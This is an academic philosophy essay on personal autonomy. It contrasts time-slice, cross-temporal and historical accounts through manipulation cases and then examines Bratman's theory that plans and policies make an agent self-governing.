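# Plans Over Time and Personal Autonomy: Between Time-Slice and Historical Accounts

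## Autonomy, endorsed desires and the problem of manipulation

Personal autonomy is the condition of governing oneself. A person is autonomous when the attitudes that direct her (her desires, values, intentions, plans and policies) count as her own. Philosophers largely agree on the standard threats to autonomy, and their favourite examples are brainwashing and addiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). They disagree about why these are threats. An addict's craving is his in one plain sense, since it occurs in him and moves him to act. When an army dictates laws to a president, an observer can identify two parties and say which is in charge, but there is no second party inside a single mind. A theory of autonomy therefore has to explain what makes some of a person's desires hers in a stronger sense than that they occur in her.

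### Liberty, blame and self-governance

Political liberty differs from personal autonomy. A people or an individual that claims political autonomy denies that outsiders have authority over some sphere of life, but a person can hold that right in full and still fail to govern herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) says that freedom concerns the ability to act without constraints (and, on some views, with enough resources to act effectively), while autonomy concerns the desires and values that move someone to act. A prisoner with firm convictions may keep her autonomy despite having almost no liberty. A rich man who wants only what his guru has trained him to want lacks autonomy, even though he is free to act on his desires. Personal autonomy is also broader than autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to impose the moral law on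 oneself. It can extend to any part of a life, and it can fail in only one part, as with a smoker who cannot quit but otherwise runs her own affairs.

Much of the writing on manipulation is about moral responsibility, and its conclusions don't automatically hold for autonomy. Someone is morally responsible for an act, roughly, if praise or blame for it would be fitting. A person who cannot tell right from wrong may still govern herself, and so do wrong autonomously without being at fault. Blame can also be fitting where autonomy looks doubtful. For example, people blame a man who breaks a promise out of weakness of will, even though he goes against what he himself stands for. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, treats excusing weak-willed acts as a defect in a theory of responsibility.

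### Frankfurt's addicts

The modern debate starts from Frankfurt's (1971) observation in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or finish a chapter. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" only for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. A second-order volition is the desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

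A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, without wanting it to move him to take the drug. This is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may be very good at working out how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

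An addict who hates his addiction wants the drug but also wants to abstain. A wanton could have the same conflicting desires, but the unwilling addict also has a volition that the desire to abstain should be the one that moves him. By forming this volition, he sides with the desire to abstain, which Frankfurt calls identifying with it. When the craving overcomes him, as it always does, he can meaningfully claim that the force behind his act was not his own, even though the craving was literally one of his desires.

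A willing addict has the same irresistible craving but is delighted with it, and would try to bring it back if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that this addict's will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he wanted. But Frankfurt also holds that he takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because part of the reason the craving moves him is that he wants it to. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, reports that Frankfurt does not hold the unwilling addict responsible. Sripada finds the pair useful because neither addict has control over what he does, so any difference in their responsibility has to come from whether the act expresses the person.

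Frankfurt made these claims about freedom of the will and responsibility, and did not present them as an account of autonomy. Later writers also used his hierarchy of desires to explain autonomy, holding that a person governs herself when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. On that reading the willing addict governs himself, which some people will already find hard to accept.

### Watson's appeal to values

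In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a desire should count as the agent's own because another desire backs it, and whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. Since these volitions are themselves desires, adding one to a conflict adds another contender without showing that its side is the agent's. A third level raises the same question. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that when a person commits herself "decisively" to a desire, no question about higher levels remains. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or a concession that the commitment, rather than the hierarchy of desires, makes the desire her own. Frankfurt kept revising this part of his view, and by the 1990s he was appealing to the agent's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's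 *Notes to Personal Autonomy*.

Watson's own proposal replaces levels of desire with a distinction between desiring and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He doesn't think there is a little to be said for it, which other considerations then outweigh. He sees nothing in it at all, and wants it anyway. Watson accordingly describes two systems in an agent:

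- The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, yields judgements about what to do, all things considered.
- The motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her.

The systems overlap a good deal, because valuing something partly consists in wanting it. When they diverge, a person can act intentionally but not freely. A kleptomaniac's thefts are an example, because his desire to steal does not depend on what he judges worth doing.

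The valuational system makes up what Watson calls the agent's standpoint. He argues that a person can disown any one of her values only by judging it from others that she keeps. She cannot disown all of them at once, because she would have no values left to judge from. This is a better answer than Frankfurt's to the question of why these attitudes and not others should settle where she stands. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes how David Velleman later put to Watson much the same question that Watson had put to Frankfurt.

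The origin of an attitude matters little in Watson's account, as one of his examples shows. A man brought up to think that divorce is always to be avoided may still feel averse to it after he no longer sees any reason to stay married. Watson denies that this aversion is one of the man's values because it persists independently of what he now judges. Its origin in his upbringing would not be enough to rule it out. But if the same upbringing had also shaped his judgement, his values and motives would agree, and Watson's test would reveal no problem.

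### When someone else installs the desires

Manipulation poses a problem here, which Matheson illustrates with a short case. Alice and Bob are ordinary adults who independently do the same thing. Both respond to reasons, and both act on psychological states they identify with. But the night before, neuroscientists implanted in Bob the states that were essential to his act. Bob therefore seems less responsible than Alice.

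Matheson's case concerns responsibility, but it can easily be adapted to autonomy. Suppose Bob wakes up wanting to give his savings to a sect because neuroscientists have implanted that desire. They have also given him a volition that the desire should move him, and a set of values on which giving the money away is the best thing he could do. He reflects, finds no objection and signs the cheque. Bob passes Frankfurt's test because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and he passes Watson's because his motives match his values. Yet it is natural to say that the neuroscientists are controlling his life.

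Adding more levels of desire or more values won't help. Both accounts define self-governance as a fit among the agent's attitudes, and anyone who can install those attitudes can also make them fit together. The worry doesn't depend on imaginary surgery either. Critics of Frankfurt have long objected that if oppression can distort what a person wants, it can equally distort her reflective judgements about what she wants.

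### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt was not troubled by such cases. As early as 1971, he imagined in a footnote that someone had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and he held that both might be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compared them to two people who, unaware of each other, each flick a switch at the same instant, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. Neither is solely responsible for the light, but each is fully responsible. The concession is limited, because Frankfurt supposes that the other person caused the addiction but not that he also caused the addict's delight in it.

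By 2002 Frankfurt held that even if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, she is morally responsible for what she does out of that character. Matheson (2013) quotes the passage at length in *Compatibilism and personal identity*. Frankfurt argues that circumstances beyond our control form every one of us, and he thinks it is irrelevant whether those circumstances were natural forces or another person's designs: "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts." He makes an exception for someone who is what he is against his will.

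Frankfurt's reply is stronger than it first looks. Some philosophers argue that manipulated agents are not responsible for what they do and that causally determined agents do not differ from them in any relevant way, so nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true. Frankfurt accepts the comparison but concludes that manipulation as such is no excuse. Anyone who disagrees has to find a relevant difference between the scientists' work and an ordinary childhood, which nobody chooses either.

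Still, many have found this result unacceptable. Alfred Mele wrote that compatibilism (the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true) would be "in dire straits" if it had nothing more attractive to offer. Frankfurt's reply is also about responsibility. Its general point about uncontrolled causes does bear on autonomy, since nobody would be autonomous if every such cause destroyed autonomy. But even if Frankfurt is right that we can blame Bob's new self for what he does with his new character, Bob might still not govern his own life.

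### Conditions on how attitudes arose

The most direct response is to look at the history that Frankfurt dismisses. On a historical account of autonomy, how a person came to have an attitude can affect whether she governs herself when she acts on it. John Christman and Alfred Mele are the best-known defenders of this approach.

In its simplest form, Christman's condition requires that the person went along with the process by which her desire developed, or would have done so had she paid attention to it, while able to reflect without distortion. Someone who learns that her love of music grew out of years of her mother's playing will usually not mind, whereas Bob, before his operation, would have minded it very much. If the scientists have also made Bob approve of the operation, Christman can answer that this approval is no evidence, because the factors that produced it interfered with his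 reflection.

Mele's condition concerns the person's capacity to assess her own values. Other people may argue with her, set her an example or bring her up in a tradition, and she can examine what they offer and accept or reject it. But they may not instil values in her in a way that bypasses this capacity. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the central idea of parallel views about responsibility in similar terms: the manipulated agent acquired the relevant attitudes in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. The bypassing does not require a manipulator. Matheson notes that Mele would judge a case the same way, at least with regard to responsibility, if a brain tumour had produced the new values.

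So Christman and Mele can distinguish Alice from Bob without treating every cause that a person did not choose as a threat to autonomy. But they have difficulty explaining why some causes undermine autonomy and others do not. Adults give a small child values when she has little capacity to assess them, yet nobody later regards most of those values as foreign to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy objects that listing the influences that "interfere" with reflection does not explain what makes an influence an interference.

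Two unusual things happened to Bob overnight. Other people gave him desires without his consent, and those desires had no connection with anything he had cared about or planned until then. Christman and Mele base their accounts on how the desires arrived, but the break with the rest of his life is a separate fact and could be what undermines his autonomy. Watson came close to this thought when he discussed desires that colour a person's judgement only while they last, so that both before and after she thinks their object not worth pursuing. The coloured judgement is suspect because it fits badly with her judgements at other times, and one can see that without knowing what caused the desire. Matheson, writing about responsibility, likewise thinks that historical theorists moved too fast from the claim that these attitudes are not Bob's own to the claim that their history must be what disqualifies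 them.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman has developed the most detailed account of how a person's attitudes can hold together over time, starting from the plans and policies people use to organise their lives. If his account is right, Bob's problem on the morning after the operation may be that his attitudes lack a certain structure over time, not that his desires lack a proper origin. He might then acquire that structure later, even though the origin of those desires would be the same.

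## Why "ahistorical" does not mean "time-slice"

If Bob could come to govern himself by living with his new desires for long enough, then his autonomy depends on more than his state of mind at any one moment, but not on where the desires came from. These claims are consistent, though they can seem inconsistent if we sort theories into only two groups, those concerned with an agent's present psychology and those concerned with how she acquired it. The consistency is easiest to see if we define the accounts by what they imply about pairs of people.

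### Definitions by comparison

- A time-slice (or snapshot) account implies that two people with the same psychology at a moment are equally autonomous at that moment.
- A cross-temporal account implies that two such people can differ in autonomy, because their attitudes may have different connections over time. But if their attitudes match throughout some stretch of time, and have the same connections during it, the two are equally autonomous, whatever first caused the attitudes.
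- A historical account implies that even people who match in both of these respects can differ in autonomy, because they came by their attitudes in different ways.

A connection over time might be an intention formed in January that leads someone to act in March, or her memory of why she made a plan, which lets her change it for a reason. The period in the comparison has to begin after the attitudes are in place, because a cross-temporal account is supposed to leave out how the person acquired them.

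An account is ahistorical if the origin of a person's attitudes makes no difference to her autonomy. Every time-slice account is ahistorical, because it counts two people with the same psychology today as equally autonomous today, however they acquired that psychology. But an ahistorical account need not be a time-slice account. Suppose someone proposed that a person governs herself only if she has kept fairly steadily to her plans for the past month. This crude proposal is ahistorical because it doesn't matter where the plans came from. It is not a time-slice account, because two people in the same state today may differ in how steadily they kept to their plans over the month.

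### The same state after different years

Ines decided a year ago to train as a nurse. She chose her courses, turned down a job whose shifts clashed with lectures, and put off her exams until the autumn when her father fell ill. Carla spent the same year enrolling on courses and dropping them. She was set on nursing one week and on carpentry the next, though she learned nothing in between that bore on the choice. This morning she is set on nursing again, and she is in the same state of mind as Ines. Since a person's state of mind includes her memories, Carla must also misremember her year and believe that she has been steady.

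On a time-slice account, Ines and Carla are equally autonomous this morning. On a cross-temporal account, Ines may be more autonomous, because by going to this afternoon's lecture she carries out a plan that has organised her year. On a historical account, they may also be equally autonomous, because nobody has bypassed Carla's capacity to assess her values, and her interest in nursing may have started just as Ines's did, in a conversation with a friend.

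Most people will feel that Carla lacks something. A time-slice theorist can reply that her bad year is only evidence about her present state. *On the Importance of History for Responsible Agency* (Vargas 2006) makes the general point that someone who thinks only an agent's present structure matters for responsibility may still have to study her past, because there may be no other way to find out what that structure is. A year of dropped courses is good evidence that this week's resolve is shallow. But in the example, Carla's resolve is as firm as Ines's, and she is just as likely to stick to it. If we still think less of her resolve, we may be failing to believe those stipulations.

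This reply has some force if the question is whether Carla governs herself this morning, but much less if it is whether she governed herself over the year. Suppose that every week she was wholeheartedly behind that week's plan. A time-slice theorist can judge the year only by its individual moments, and Carla passes the test at each of them. The theorist must therefore conclude that she governed herself all year, even though she undid in one week what she had done the week before. That is hard to accept, and a theorist who also considers how the weeks were connected can deny it.

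### The same year from different origins

Tom and Victor each spend a year setting up a violin workshop. They save money, buy tools, move into cheaper flats, and postpone opening from spring to autumn when a landlord pulls out. Their thoughts and plans match day by day, and neither remembers how his interest in violins began. Tom got his interest from an uncle, while neuroscientists implanted Victor's without his consent the night before the year started.

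At the end of the year Tom and Victor are in the same state, so they are equally autonomous on a time-slice account. They are also equally autonomous on a cross-temporal account, because their attitudes have had the same connections all year. Only a historical theorist can say that Victor is less autonomous than Tom.

| | Ines and Carla: same state today, different years | Tom and Victor: same year, different origins |
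| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-slice account | Equally autonomous today | Equally autonomous |
| Cross-temporal account | Can differ | Equally autonomous |
| Historical account | Depends on the account | Can differ |

Examples in the literature tend to vary continuity and origin together. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) describes a standard case about autonomy, that of "psychological twins". Two people have exactly similar mental structures, but one developed hers in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Weimer argues that, since the twins' present mental structures are the same, it seems we can distinguish them only by how those structures came about. But if the brainwashing is recent, the victim is like Bob on the morning after his operation, and differs from her twin in continuity as well as in origin. To find out which difference matters, we have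 to vary them separately, as with Ines and Carla, who differ only in continuity, and Tom and Victor, who differ only in origin.

Weimer recognises that a theory of autonomy need not be about either present mental structure or history. He mentions one on which a person's autonomy with respect to a value depends on whether there are good reasons, independent of her, for identifying with it. Two people with the same psychology could then differ in autonomy because only one of them has such reasons, and the origin of the value would still be irrelevant. So this theory too is ahistorical but not a time-slice account. Weimer sets it aside because he thinks it has little to do with self-rule.

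He also reports that Christman has moved away from his original condition. Christman's later condition is that the person would not feel alienated from an attitude if she reflected on it at length in light of its history. This is still a historical account by the test used here, because Tom and Victor would have different histories to reflect on.

### Nozick's sequences

The term "current time-slice" comes from a debate about economic justice. In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that people are entitled to what they acquired legitimately or received from someone who was entitled to it, so nobody can tell whether a distribution of goods is just without knowing how it came about. A thief is not entitled to money that his victims might have given him freely but didn't.

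Nozick contrasts this with current time-slice principles, on which the justice of a distribution depends only on who has what now. Such a principle implies that two distributions with the same profile are equally just, even if people have swapped places. If it is just for one person to have ten and another five, it is equally just for the second to have ten and the first five. Nozick points out that a traditional socialist could not accept this, because he would object to the owners of capital receiving what the workers had earned, even if the distribution had the right shape.

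Nozick then says he has described his opponents too narrowly. An egalitarian might give someone more this year to make up for having had less last year. This egalitarian needs last year's figures as well as this year's, so he isn't applying a current time-slice principle. But he still doesn't ask whether people earned, inherited or stole what they had last year. Nozick thinks "nothing is changed" by adding the earlier figures. He calls all such principles "unhistorical" and counts current time-slice principles as one kind. His terminology therefore already allowed for principles that concern more than one moment but aren't historical.

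Nozick's classification gets messier as he goes on. Distributing goods by IQ, for instance, would require information that isn't in a list of holdings, but he does not count it as historical because it does not depend on what anyone did. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, remarks that Nozick begins with a simple contrast between historical and patterned principles but ends up with at least three categories, perhaps four, which are hard to keep apart.

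Nozick thought that anyone who applied a utilitarian or egalitarian principle to a sequence of distributions over time would "inherit the difficulties of his more myopic comrades". Last year's figures may partly reflect who worked and who stole, but nobody can recover that information from them. A historical theorist of autonomy could make the same complaint about plans, since a record of Victor's year, however detailed, would not show how his interest in violins began. This is a defect if the origin of his interest matters, and only manipulation cases can settle whether it does.

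The comparison with plans is also imperfect because Nozick's egalitarian works with a series of separate lists, and it makes no difference to him whether people's holdings in March grew out of their holdings in January. On a cross-temporal account of autonomy, such links are essential. Suppose a machine wiped Ines's mind every night and by morning replaced her attitudes with exactly the ones she would have had anyway. Snapshots of her attitudes would look the same as before, but her January plan would no longer lead her to attend a lecture in March. A cross-temporal theorist therefore needs more information than Nozick's egalitarian, though not the information about origins that a historical theorist wants.

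### How the two ideas ran together

In *Responsibility and History* (2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use similar vocabulary, arguing that moral responsibility is "an essentially historical notion". In their theory, a person is responsible for an act only if it comes from a mechanism (such as her ordinary practical reasoning) that responds to reasons and is her own. Whether the mechanism responds to reasons depends on what she is like at roughly the time she acts, but whether it is her own depends partly on the past.

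Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, argue partly from cases in which we trace responsibility back to an earlier time. Two people may be equally out of control after drinking, yet one is responsible for what he does because of how he got into that state. They conclude that responsibility in such cases depends on how someone's snapshot properties were "put in place". Bratman had objected that these examples show that history can make someone responsible when his condition at the time would not, but not that his condition at the time is never enough. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the examples are not decisive, but they find it odd that history should matter only when the agent is unresponsive to reasons.

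Their wording suggests a choice between the properties an agent has at a moment and the process that gave her those properties, and it leaves out what happens to an attitude once she has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on compatibilism makes an inference that relies on this omission. It defines "internalist" theories of free will and responsibility as theories on which the way an agent acquired her psychological structure is irrelevant, and concludes: "Internalist theories are thus current time-slice theories." It compares the properties in these theories to weight and shape, which an object has regardless of its past, and the properties in historical theories to being a sunburn, since a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it.

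But the "thus" does not follow, because some ordinary properties are like neither weight nor sunburn. Whether a patient's fever has been steady since Monday depends on Tuesday's temperature as well as today's, but not on which infection started the fever.

The supplement has only two categories, so it has to put Bratman's theory in one of them. It calls the theory historical because Bratman explains a person's intentions at a time partly by their relations to her past activities and future commitments. The supplement infers that he would not hold people responsible if manipulation had severed the connections between their present mental lives and their pasts. That may well be right, but his objection would be to the break itself, whatever caused it. A blow to the head could cause the same break, and Bratman could not raise this objection against a manipulator who left the connections intact.

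Treating "ahistorical" and "time-slice" as synonyms causes trouble when someone argues that a snapshot isn't enough for responsibility or autonomy and that the origin of attitudes must therefore matter. It is often harmless elsewhere, as in criticism of Frankfurt's and Watson's original theories, which are both ahistorical and time-slice. Watson discussed the distinction in 2001, in a review essay on Fischer and Ravizza's book. Bratman made a related point in his exchange with them. They report him as holding that manipulation cases show only that a "mere time-slice mesh" is insufficient for responsibility. A mesh is a fit among attitudes of the kind that Frankfurt and Watson describe.

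### Whether any fact about the past counts as history

One could reasonably object to calling Bratman's theory ahistorical. On one natural definition, a property is nonhistorical if whether something has it at a given time does not depend on any fact about its past. Weight is nonhistorical in this sense, unlike being someone's sibling. Autonomy would then be historical on any cross-temporal account, because Ines and Carla differ this morning only in what happened last year, and the encyclopedia would be right to classify Bratman with Mele.

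This definition is fine as long as we remember that it covers only one of two questions: whether any fact about a person's past affects her autonomy now, and whether the origin of her attitudes does. Frankfurt answers no to both, and Mele answers yes to both. A cross-temporal theorist answers yes to the first and no to the second. If we allow only two groups, she has to go with either Frankfurt or Mele, and neither choice is absurd. But if we put her with Mele because she thinks last year matters to autonomy, it would be a mistake to conclude that she must also think it matters where Victor's interest in violins came from.

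The wide definition also includes more than most people in this debate intend. Vargas, still writing about responsibility, notes that deliberation takes time, so a theory that requires an agent to deliberate before acting requires something of her recent past. He doesn't think this makes the theory historical, because he takes the dispute to be about whether the desires and values she brings to her deliberation must have had a particular history. He reports that David Zimmerman drew the same distinction, calling structures that take time "process-historical" and theories that require a certain source "source-historical".

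If including ten minutes of weighing a job offer does not make a theory historical in the disputed sense, it is unclear why including ten months of carrying out a plan should. One could object that the ten minutes are part of the decision and the earlier months are only background, but this does not fit someone who settles a question in spring and acts in autumn without reopening it. She makes no new decision in between, so the process that led to her act goes back to spring.

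### Origin and maintenance

A harder problem for the distinction is that persistence is causal. Ines intends to become a nurse today largely because she intended it yesterday. A cross-temporal theorist therefore cares about what caused today's intention, and a critic could say that this makes the theory historical.

We can separate what first caused an attitude from what has maintained it since. Suppose a woman took up running because a bully at school had shamed her about her weight, and twenty years later she still runs because she enjoys it and has arranged her week around it. The bullying first caused her desire to run, but her enjoyment and weekly routine have maintained it. A historical theorist may want to know about the bully, while a cross-temporal theorist wants to know about the twenty years since, and would want to know the same things if a kind teacher had introduced her to running.

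An attitude can be developed autonomously and still fail to be autonomous later, as Mele shows with an example that Weimer retells. After careful reflection, an addiction specialist decides to make herself a heroin addict to experience certain phenomena directly. She succeeds, but later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought. She judges that she should get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but she can't.

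Mele concludes that someone autonomously possesses a desire during a period only if she could shed it during that period or does not rationally judge it best to shed it. He calls this constraint "non-historical", although it applies to a period rather than an instant. But applying to a period doesn't make his view cross-temporal, because one could check whether she meets the constraint at each moment without asking how the moments are connected.

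Bratman described the opposite case in his exchange with Fischer and Ravizza about responsibility. A neurosurgeon operates on his brain without his knowledge and gives him a new hierarchy of desires. Its continued presence is strongly responsive to reasons, so he would lose the desires if he found good enough reason to. The origin of these desires is objectionable, but the way they are maintained is not. Bratman says that the neurosurgeon deserves moral criticism, but that this does not mean she has failed to create a responsible agent.

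Fischer and Ravizza disagree, but they say only that the person is not responsible "at least not at first". He could become responsible, perhaps soon after the operation, by taking responsibility for the implanted mechanism, which might involve finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. So although they call responsibility historical, the event they require can happen after the surgery. Vargas calls theirs a positive historical condition, which requires that something happened, and Mele's a negative one, which requires that something did not happen.

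Even Mele's condition covers more than a value's origin. As Weimer sets it out, it also concerns whether the bypassing has left the person practically unable to shed the value. To apply it to Victor, we would have to ask how he got his interest in violins and whether he can still give it up.

The boundary between origin and maintenance is sometimes vague. A child absorbs her parents' religion over many years, and there may be no date on which she stops acquiring it and starts maintaining it. Someone else can also be involved in both, as when a sect leader recruits a person and then controls what she reads for the next decade. A cross-temporal theorist can object to the decade of control without objecting to the recruitment. If the machine from the earlier example rewrites someone's attitudes every night, her attitudes have a new origin each morning and she never maintains any of them herself.

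Weimer accepts that maintenance matters but still thinks that autonomy is historical, because on his view a person must both develop and maintain her attitudes autonomously. A cross-temporal account differs in having no requirement about how her attitudes developed. On such an account, autonomy depends entirely on the connections that come after the attitudes have formed, and persistence alone is not enough. An addict's craving can last for twenty years, as a plan can, without becoming any more his own.

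## How plans and policies come to speak for an agent

Anyone who gives plans a special role in autonomy has to explain what a plan does over twenty years that a craving does not. Bratman's explanation starts from the theory of intention he set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), well before he applied it to autonomy.

### Settling questions in advance

Ruth runs a team of analysts. On Monday she decides that the team will present its results to a client on Friday of the following week. Before that decision, she had not settled whether or when to present. Now she treats the question as settled and makes other decisions on that basis. She books a train, asks a colleague to check the figures and turns down an invitation for the Friday. A desire to present, however strong, would not have settled the question, because she could have had that desire while still wondering whether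 she would present.

People have to settle things in advance because nobody can act at a distance in time, as Ferrero points out in *Agency and time* (2022). Ruth can't give Friday's presentation on Monday. She can only take a first step and rely on herself to take the others later. She also needs to settle things in advance because she has limited time to think and other people need to know what she is going to do.

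For the same reasons, her plan is partial. She hasn't decided who will speak or what to put on the slides, and there is little point in doing so before the figures are ready. On the theory that Bratman summarises in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), an unfinished plan leaves the planner with problems of means, such as finding a speaker, and filters the possible solutions. Ruth doesn't consider an analyst whose leave she has already approved for that week.

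These effects depend on norms that apply to intentions but not to desires:

- Consistency requires that a person could carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs were true. Ruth may want to be both with the client and at her son's concert on Friday afternoon, but it would be irrational to intend both.
- Means-end coherence requires her to intend whatever she believes is necessary for what she intends. Stone, in a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (Bratman's 2018 collection), gives the example of a man who intends to become a lawyer but doesn't intend to go to law school.
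- Stability requires some resistance to reopening a question that she has settled.

An unfinished plan leaves a problem to solve because of the norm of means-end coherence, and the other two norms rule out some solutions.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies the norms. Bratman first argued that people who follow them generally get more of what they care about, and later added that the norms reflect conditions of self-governance. Stone thinks the later argument is unnecessary. If someone said he intended to become a lawyer but had no interest in the means, Stone would ask whether he was joking, because a state that did nothing to make action coherent wouldn't be an intention. On both views, intentions serve to organise action over time, and Bratman builds his account of autonomy on this claim.

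### A policy about anger

Bratman calls a general intention a policy. Ruth, for example, intends to check every set of figures twice, whoever the client is. A self-governing policy is a policy about which considerations to give weight to in deliberation, and how much.

Two years ago Ruth lost her temper with an analyst and gave someone else the promotion he had earned. She was ashamed, and adopted a policy of giving her anger no weight in decisions at work. Now she has to choose a speaker. Paul is the best one available, but yesterday he made her look foolish in front of her boss, and she would love to leave him out. Her policy removes one consideration from the choice, but it doesn't stop her from being angry or settle whom to choose. She compares the candidates' speaking, their knowledge of the figures and their other commitments, leaves aside the pleasure of snubbing Paul, and picks him.

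Frankfurt would describe Ruth as having a second-order volition that her anger not move her, and Watson would object that this only adds another desire to the conflict. A policy differs from a desire because the norms of planning apply to it. Ruth can't rationally combine her policy with one of punishing people who embarrass her, and she would need a reason to give her own policy up.

Her policy also differs from the value judgements to which Watson appealed, because she may think that another manager who gave some weight to justified anger would be making no mistake. *Structures of Agency*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an earlier collection of Bratman's essays, explains that he wants room for such cases because what people value often goes beyond what they judge to be good. A parent, for example, values her own child's welfare more than other children's without believing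 that it is objectively more important. For Bratman, valuing something in this way can consist in having a policy of giving it weight.

The reviewer is not convinced that such policies work as Bratman describes. Bratman claims that a policy against giving weight to one's desire for revenge rules out reasoning from "I desire revenge" and also reasoning from the thought that revenge is a justifying consideration. The reviewer replies that these are different considerations, and that someone who reasons in the second way isn't taking her desire into account at all. Ruth, for example, is unlikely to think that leaving Paul out would satisfy her anger. She is much more likely to think that he needs humbling, which is a thought about Paul, so a policy that excludes only her desire misses the usual case. She could extend the policy to anything that seems important to her only because she is angry,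 but then she has to recognise such considerations while she is angry. The objection shows that good policies are hard to formulate and follow, but not that they can't shape deliberation.

### The argument from personal identity

A deep-seated resentment could shape Ruth's decisions too. Bratman therefore has to explain why Ruth herself is in charge when her policy guides her deliberation or, in his terms, why the policy has the authority to "speak for" her. He offered an explanation in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), which begins from three features of adult human beings: they reflect on their motives, form plans and policies, and see themselves as lasting agents who begin, develop and complete projects. His argument connects these features in the following main steps.

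1. On Lockean theories of personal identity, which take their name from John Locke, psychological ties between different times make someone the same person at those times.
2. Intentions and plans have the role of creating and supporting such ties.
3. Policies are general, so they do this across more of a person's life than a single intention does. Self-governing policies also shape the reasoning that leads to her other decisions.
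4. When these policies guide her deliberation, she is therefore under the guidance of something that helps make her one person over time, and this amounts to her guiding herself.

Beliefs and desires can last for years, just as intentions can. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman gives intentions more weight because he is interested in connections, in which a state at one time refers to something at another, rather than in persistence. Ruth has believed since childhood that Paris is the capital of France, but her belief today doesn't refer to her belief of ten years ago. When she remembers losing her temper, however, her memory refers to an experience she herself had. When she adopted her policy, she was thinking of decisions she herself would make later, and when she sets her anger aside this week, she understands herself to be carrying out that policy.

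If the argument works, it also stops the regress that troubled Frankfurt. A self-governing policy gets its authority from its role in the person's life, not from being at a higher level than the desires it concerns, so it needs no further policy to back it up. Bratman returned to the subject in *Three Theories of Self-Governance* (2004), to which he still referred readers in *Rational Planning Agency*. He has also written about responsibility, but this argument is about autonomy. *Planning Agency, Autonomous Agency*, another of his essays on autonomy, opens with the observation that people sometimes seem to direct their own actions.

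### From unity over time to authority now

The last step is the weakest. Memories also tie a person's life together, and Locke thought them especially important, but Ruth's memory of her first day at school has no authority over whom she sends to the client. So an attitude can help make someone the same person over time without speaking for her on any practical question.

Christopher Franklin makes a similar objection about desires in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time* (2016). His example is an unwilling addict who craves cocaine. Tending to bring about action is part of what makes any state a desire, and the craving is connected with many of the addict's other desires, beliefs and intentions. Franklin concludes that the craving creates Lockean ties just as a policy does, even though the addict is alienated from it. A state can therefore create such ties without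 speaking for the agent. Franklin goes further and rejects any attempt to explain what an agent identifies with at a time by her identity over time.

Bratman could say that a craving affects later states but, unlike a plan, does not refer to them. But addicts can also make plans. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, mentions an "unwilling but planning addict", whose intentions are stable although his actions are not attributable to him in the relevant sense. Such a man might save money for weeks and cancel appointments to meet his dealer. His intentions refer to one another and organise his time, even though he hates what he is doing.

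Bratman published a reply to Franklin in 2017, *A Planning Theory of Self-Governance*, and his other recent work bases authority on more than Lockean ties. In Ferrero's summary of a later chapter by Bratman, plan states provide self-governance at a time only if they help constitute and support the agent's persistence as the same agent and also shape her practical reasoning in the appropriate way. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) similarly requires that a person's standpoint guide her choices and be coherent enough for there to be a clear place where she stands. The memory of a first day at school doesn't meet these further requirements. Neither does the planning addict's intention, if it guides only his search for means and reflects no policy about what to give weight to.

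This makes the account more plausible, but I think it still needs the Lockean ties. Even if Ruth's policy settles what she will treat as a reason, I don't think that is enough to explain why she governs herself when she follows it, since moods and hypnosis can also affect what people treat as reasons. The Lockean role lets Bratman explain why a policy's influence is Ruth's own while a mood's may not be. On this version neither role is sufficient by itself, and Franklin's addict is no longer a counterexample.

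A harder case is an addict who resigns himself to his craving and adopts a policy of putting it first, because his days go worse when he resists. This policy shapes his reasoning and organises his life, but he may still wish he were rid of it. In 2000 Bratman excluded such cases by requiring the agent to be "satisfied" with her policy, meaning roughly that none of her other self-governing policies undermines it. Franklin objects that this requirement excludes too much. In his example, Kevin is torn between spending his summer on philosophy and devoting it to his family. After a moment of awakening, he judges that devoting it to his family would be best, all things considered, and decides to do so on that basis. Franklin thinks that Kevin determines his own decision even if he isn't satisfied with the policy that motivates it.

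So without the satisfaction requirement, the account counts the resigned addict as autonomous, but adding the requirement seems to exclude Kevin. It wouldn't help to say that Kevin comes to identify with one side by making his decision. Franklin points out that Bratman needs the identification to come first, because it is meant to help explain why the decision is Kevin's. I think Kevin's case is good evidence that not every autonomous decision requires settled policies, but it doesn't show that such policies never make a decision autonomous.

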